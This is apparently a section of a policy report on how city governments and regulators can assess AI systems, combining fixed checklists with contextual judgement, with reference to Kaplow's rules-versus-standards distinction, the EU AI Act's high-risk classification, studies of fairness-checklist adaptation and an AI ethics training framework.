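Contextual assessment starts from a system's purpose, but some systems have no single purpose. Suppose a city gives 5,000 employees a chatbot to help with office work. One uses it to tidy an email, another to summarise a child-protection file and a third to draft letters refusing benefits. The city could not have listed all these uses in advance, and each raises different questions about fairness and accountability.

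Evidence on how assessors cope with this is especially scarce. Schnitzer and colleagues observed 11 employees, who classified systems more confidently when the purpose was clear and often struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development. A sample this small shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The best reply is to assess each important use instead of the chatbot in general. The city could allow emails and translations straight away, require an assessment before anyone uses the chatbot for decisions about benefits or children, and check a sample of its logs for unexpected uses. Tests of the underlying model for problems such as invented facts could serve all of these uses. This would cover most of what employees do with the city's chatbot, but it would miss their use of other chatbots, such as when a caseworker pastes a claimant's letter into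 one on her own phone.

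## Combining fixed items with judgement

A city with 200 AI systems lacks the resources to study each one in depth, but it would misjudge some of them if it used the same checklist for all. Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide how specific to make a law.

### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is settled before or after people act. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because lawmakers set it in advance and drivers know what it requires before they set off. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court or an official decides afterwards, case by case, what was reasonable for the road and the weather.

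A checklist works like a rule, while a contextual assessment is closer to a standard. In a contextual assessment, the assessor can still set the criterion before the system affects anyone, but usually only after the developers have built it.

Kaplow separates this question of timing from how complex a law should be. A checklist could cap false positives at one level for systems that offer help and at a much lower level for systems that start fraud investigations. It would still be a rule, because its author chose both numbers in advance. Complex rules can therefore handle some differences between cases that simple rules miss, but they take more work to write, and the author has to anticipate each difference.

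Rules typically take more work to create than standards, because someone has to decide their content in advance. Standards tend to take more work to apply, because each user has to interpret them for the case at hand. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A developer who knows that every hiring tool needs an appeals process can build one in from the start, while one who knows only that the tool must be "accountable" may have to redesign it after the assessment.

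A standard also gives organisations more room to bargain. A company usually knows better than the assessor what a safeguard would cost, so it can exaggerate the cost when the assessor decides what is reasonable.

### When a rule pays for itself

A simple formula shows when the extra cost of writing a rule is worth paying. Let F_R and F_S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and c_R and c_S the costs of applying each to one case. For n cases, the rule costs F_R + n × c_R and the standard costs F_S + n × c_S. The two totals are equal when:

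n = (F_R − F_S) / (c_S − c_R)

Suppose a detailed checklist costs €500,000 to write and €2,000 per system to apply, while guidance for contextual assessors costs €100,000 to write and €10,000 per system to apply (these figures are invented). The total costs are equal at n = 400,000 / 8,000 = 50 systems, so the checklist is cheaper if the city has more than 50.

This leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose the checklist produces three more wrong verdicts per hundred systems than the assessors would, and each wrong verdict does €300,000 of damage, mostly to people who lose payments they are entitled to. That adds an average of €9,000 per system, which raises the checklist's total to €11,000.

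| Number of systems | Contextual assessment | Checklist | Checklist, with its extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €200,000 | €520,000 | €610,000 |
| 50 | €600,000 | €600,000 | €1,050,000 |
| 200 | €2,100,000 | €900,000 | €2,700,000 |

The checklist now costs more to write and more for each system, so it never pays for itself. If its extra mistakes cost €4,000 per system instead of €9,000, it would break even after 100 systems, but at €8,000 or more it would never break even.

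The answer therefore depends heavily on how many extra mistakes the checklist causes, and nobody has good figures for that. The checklist could even cause fewer mistakes than contextual assessment, since contextual assessors often disagree with one another and cannot all be right. The city also has a reason to ignore these mistakes, because other people pay for most of them. With 200 systems, its finance department would see a €1.2 million saving from the checklist, but the total cost to the city and its residents would be €600,000 higher.

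The calculation assumes that the city uses one method for everything, but the city could reserve contextual assessment for the systems that can do the most damage. Lawmakers can also divide requirements among legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which concerns the most advanced AI, offers a framework for deciding how specific the requirements should be at each level. For hiring software, a law could require fairness, a regulator could require employers to compare selection rates, and a voluntary standard could give the formula for the comparison.

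Four designs combine fixed items with judgement in a single assessment:

| Design | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting list | The questions that decide which systems get a full assessment | The full assessment |
| Written reasons | The question | The answer, and whether it is good enough |
| Minimum requirements | What every system must have | What else this system needs |
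| Reassessment triggers | The changes that reopen the case | The new verdict |

### A short list that sorts systems

Suppose 20 of a city's 200 systems need a full assessment. A short checklist correctly flags 16 of them, along with 14 others that don't need one. The city then pays for 30 full assessments instead of 200, which saves €1.7 million at €10,000 each. But four risky systems never get a full assessment, and improving the full assessments would not catch them. These mistakes are also harder to discover than unnecessary referrals, because an assessor will notice that a flagged system is harmless, but nobody examines the systems that weren't flagged.

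Canada's scored questionnaire sorts systems in this way, and so does the EU's AI Act, which imposes most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, classifies it by its intended purpose, and national authorities supervise. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder to escape the high-risk class by describing a system vaguely. A chatbot presented as suitable for almost anything would count as high-risk unless the company consistently excluded high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) explains that putting a person in charge of the final decision does not change the class either.

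Honest people can still misread the questions. When Schnitzer and colleagues watched employees classify their own systems, several answered the question on banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system instead of considering what it was for. This often led to the wrong class. Of the 67 employees who later used the tool unobserved, nine mentioned trouble with a question about whether other EU laws require an outside assessment of the product. The answer can depend on any of 20 laws. The tool offered contact details for an expert, but people who misread a question may not realise they need help, and only six of the 67 opened them.

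A city can reduce the risk by treating "don't know" as a reason for a full assessment. It can also fully assess a random sample of the systems that the list let through. In the example, the list let through 170 systems, four of them risky. If the city assessed 17 of the 170, it would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of the four. The sample would probably miss any particular risky system, but after several years of sampling the city would have a reasonable idea of how often its list misses one.

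Sometimes the list itself is incomplete because its author did not think of a use. The AI Act provides for a yearly review of its list of high-risk uses, and the Commission can add uses that are at least as risky as those already listed. However, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that neither the Act's original impact assessment nor later guidance gives a specific method for calculating risk, so people could easily disagree about whether a new use qualifies.

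### Items that demand a written reason

The AI Act also lets a provider argue that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the high-risk list, for instance because the system only does preparatory work for an assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the requirement to register these systems in a public database but simplified it. The provider must still document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. Requiring written reasons is sensible here because the provider has to justify leaving the high-risk class.

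The design fails if nobody competent reads the reasons. Suppose a company writes that its software "only puts job applications in order, and recruiters make every decision". This sounds reasonable to a reader who doesn't know that recruiters rarely get past the first 20 names. The authorities can ask for the company's reasons but may never do so. If they have time to read only 50 of 1,000 explanations, they should pick some at random, so that no company can count on being ignored.

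In the tool that Schnitzer and colleagues tested, employees could explain their answers in a text box. They liked the box, and it helped document their thinking, but what they wrote in it did not affect the tool's result.

Before its staff sign a five-year contract, a city should ask them why they rejected a less intrusive method. If it asks afterwards, they will probably just justify the contract.

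### Minimums that judgement may raise but not waive

Some systems cannot be exempted, however well a company writes its reasons. According to *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, providers cannot use the AI Act's exemption for a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate them.

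A city could set similar minimums for its benefits model. Every claimant whose payments stop because of a flag would have to get a clear explanation and be able to reach someone who can restore them. An assessor could demand more, such as two weeks' warning for people with no savings, but could not approve the system without both minimums. Letting assessors add requirements but not waive them makes sense when most of the pressure on them is to approve.

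But the minimum can easily become the target, because an assessor who asks for two weeks' warning has to defend the request to an impatient project manager, while one who accepts the minimum doesn't have to explain anything. The city could require assessors who accept the minimum to write down why it is enough for the system they are assessing.

A minimum can also do harm in a case its author didn't foresee. Suppose the school authority had to inform both parents whenever its model flagged a child for absence. This would protect most families from secret profiling, but a letter could endanger the family hiding from a violent father. An assessor who saw the danger would have no power to waive the requirement. The authority could let an independent official grant exceptions, but if the official grants them too freely, the requirement stops being a minimum. A better rule would have the authority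 inform a parent only when this puts nobody in danger, although somebody would still have to judge the danger.

### Triggers for reassessment

A correct assessment can be wrong a year later because people use the system differently. Under the AI Act, an organisation that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the duties of a provider. Data Protection Report gives the example of creating an AI agent to sift CVs. An employer that bought a general office assistant and used it to build one could therefore become responsible for much more than it expected.

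A trigger for reassessment has to cover changes in how a system is used. If a city switches from using a model to offer help to using it to investigate fraud, a rule that requires reassessment only when the software changes would not apply, because the model stays the same.

Even a trigger based on use can fail if the change is gradual. Suppose caseworkers start by phoning every flagged household. In February they pass 1% of the flags to the fraud team, in March 3%, and by December 40%. Nobody decides to change the system's purpose, so nobody reports a change. The city could catch this by requiring a new assessment once more than 5% of flags lead to an investigation, but it would need to count the investigations and to have anticipated them as a possible use. A fixed review date helps with changes the city did not anticipate.

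If there are so many triggers that a team has to report every software update, the team will soon start writing "no significant change" without checking. It is too early to say how well the EU's triggers work for most listed uses, because the duties attached to them do not apply until December 2027.

### What it takes to adapt a checklist

Another way to combine the two approaches is to start with a general checklist and adapt it to each system. Checklist authors often recommend this without explaining how to do it. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, 2024) studied the work involved by interviewing 13 practitioners from seven organisations. In sessions of about an hour, participants described a recent project, edited the *AI Fairness Checklist* from the earlier Microsoft research while thinking aloud, and drew storyboards of how their team would adapt it.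 Three had already used that checklist at work.

The participants first had to decide which items to keep, change, remove or add. Those in health care, for example, needed items on American privacy law. One team discussed its ethics checklist either during a half-day meeting at the start of each project or in a separate meeting. Some participants also wanted to reorganise the list by theme, because their projects did not follow its six stages.

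They then had to turn items into tasks that someone could finish. One participant loved an item about who gains or loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" For the benefits model, the team might turn it into "By 1 March, find out whether caseworkers can cancel a flag without a manager's approval." Someone has to think of that task, assign it and decide whether it is more urgent than the team's other work.

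Participants also wanted the tasks to fit into existing routines. One suggested adding them to privacy reviews instead of creating a separate review, since people were already tired of reviews. Others wanted them in project management software. Madaio and colleagues note that this software is often designed for one-time tasks, whereas teams have to keep returning to fairness. A team that marks "check error rates by group" as complete in March may not check them again in September.

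Participants mostly expected project managers to do this work, with help from data scientists, because project managers already handled legal compliance. Far fewer mentioned experts from outside the team, although one in health care wanted to involve clinicians, nurses and the person who does the billing. It was much less clear who would decide whether a task had been done well or whether the project should stop. Several participants wanted someone to approve the answers, but most did not think they had a colleague with enough expertise.

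The work was useful in itself because it made teams talk about fairness early. One manager said their team would agree at the start on why a model needed data on race or gender, for example to measure unequal effects, and could refer back to that reason when the question came up again. But the same manager feared that people would treat the list as "busywork" if a compliance officer imposed it, and thought it useful only to people who engage with it in good faith.

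A team acting in bad faith could adapt the list by deleting whatever might embarrass it. Items that no team may delete would limit this, as would requiring someone outside the team to approve deletions. Carelessly reusing an adapted list is also a risk. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that adapted a documentation template for one dataset and then reused it for another that seemed similar. The adapted version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. Starting from the general list each time is safer.

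Adaptation also changes the earlier calculation. If it costs €3,000 per system but reduces the cost of the checklist's extra mistakes from €9,000 to €4,000, the checklist costs €9,000 per system in total, compared with €10,000 for a contextual assessment. It then pays for itself after 400 systems, whereas without adaptation it never would. It is unknown whether adaptation prevents mistakes, because the study relied on what people remembered or imagined doing, and the researchers did not observe teams at work or check whether their products became fairer. Most participants also worked for large technology companies.

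### A checklist for noticing problems

A checklist can also simply help people notice problems before they start to reason about them. The October 2026 training framework in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses one this way. Its checklist has questions under each of the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The list is deliberately incomplete, and people are supposed to change the questions and add their own.

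The training has four steps. Participants use the checklist to find ethical issues and pick the most serious, then match each issue to one or more of the seven requirements. They choose measures to deal with the issues, using a long list of suggestions as help. Finally, they look for conflicts between requirements and explain which trade-offs they would accept.

In one exercise, a self-driving taxi takes a passenger to an airport. He gets out, but the app fails to open the boot, which contains his suitcase and medication. The taxi leaves for its next destination. A remote operator sees this but does not send the taxi back, and the company records a lost item. The passenger recovers the suitcase two days later.

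A question about human oversight might lead a group to notice that the operator could see the problem and did nothing. The group could treat this as a matter of oversight or safety. It might propose that the taxi wait until the boot opens. But in another part of the exercise, a taxi stops outside a hospital and blocks an ambulance, so a taxi that waits too long could cause a new danger. The checklist helps start this discussion but does not determine how long the taxi should wait.

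Groups may choose only eight measures in this exercise. Prégent and Grinbaum found that people reviewing a project often wanted dozens, and that the limit made them set priorities. Engineers tended instead to concentrate on one technical fault. Lawyers quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness. Discussion did not always produce agreement, and Prégent and Grinbaum advise trainers to accept this.

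A city deciding whether to launch a system needs someone to settle disagreements that a training session can leave open. The exercises are also easier than real work because they provide the context. The taxi exercise states what the operator saw and how the company recorded the suitcase, which a real assessor might need weeks to find out.

The exercises focus on practical improvements to a system. Participants may conclude that nobody should use it if they explain why the available measures would not be enough. This is a reasonable demand, but the trainer might treat an objection to profiling in principle, such as the one Amsterdam's Participation Council made, as a broader social question outside the exercise.

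Prégent and Grinbaum tried the framework in 11 pilots with 432 people, including 250 engineering students in one pilot. They used informal feedback to improve the materials and did not measure what participants learned. The pilots therefore show that people can complete the exercises, but not that the checklist helps them notice more problems. Trainers could test this fairly easily, because the project-review exercises deliberately include both obvious and hidden problems. They could give the checklist to a random half of the groups and count how many hidden problems each group finds.
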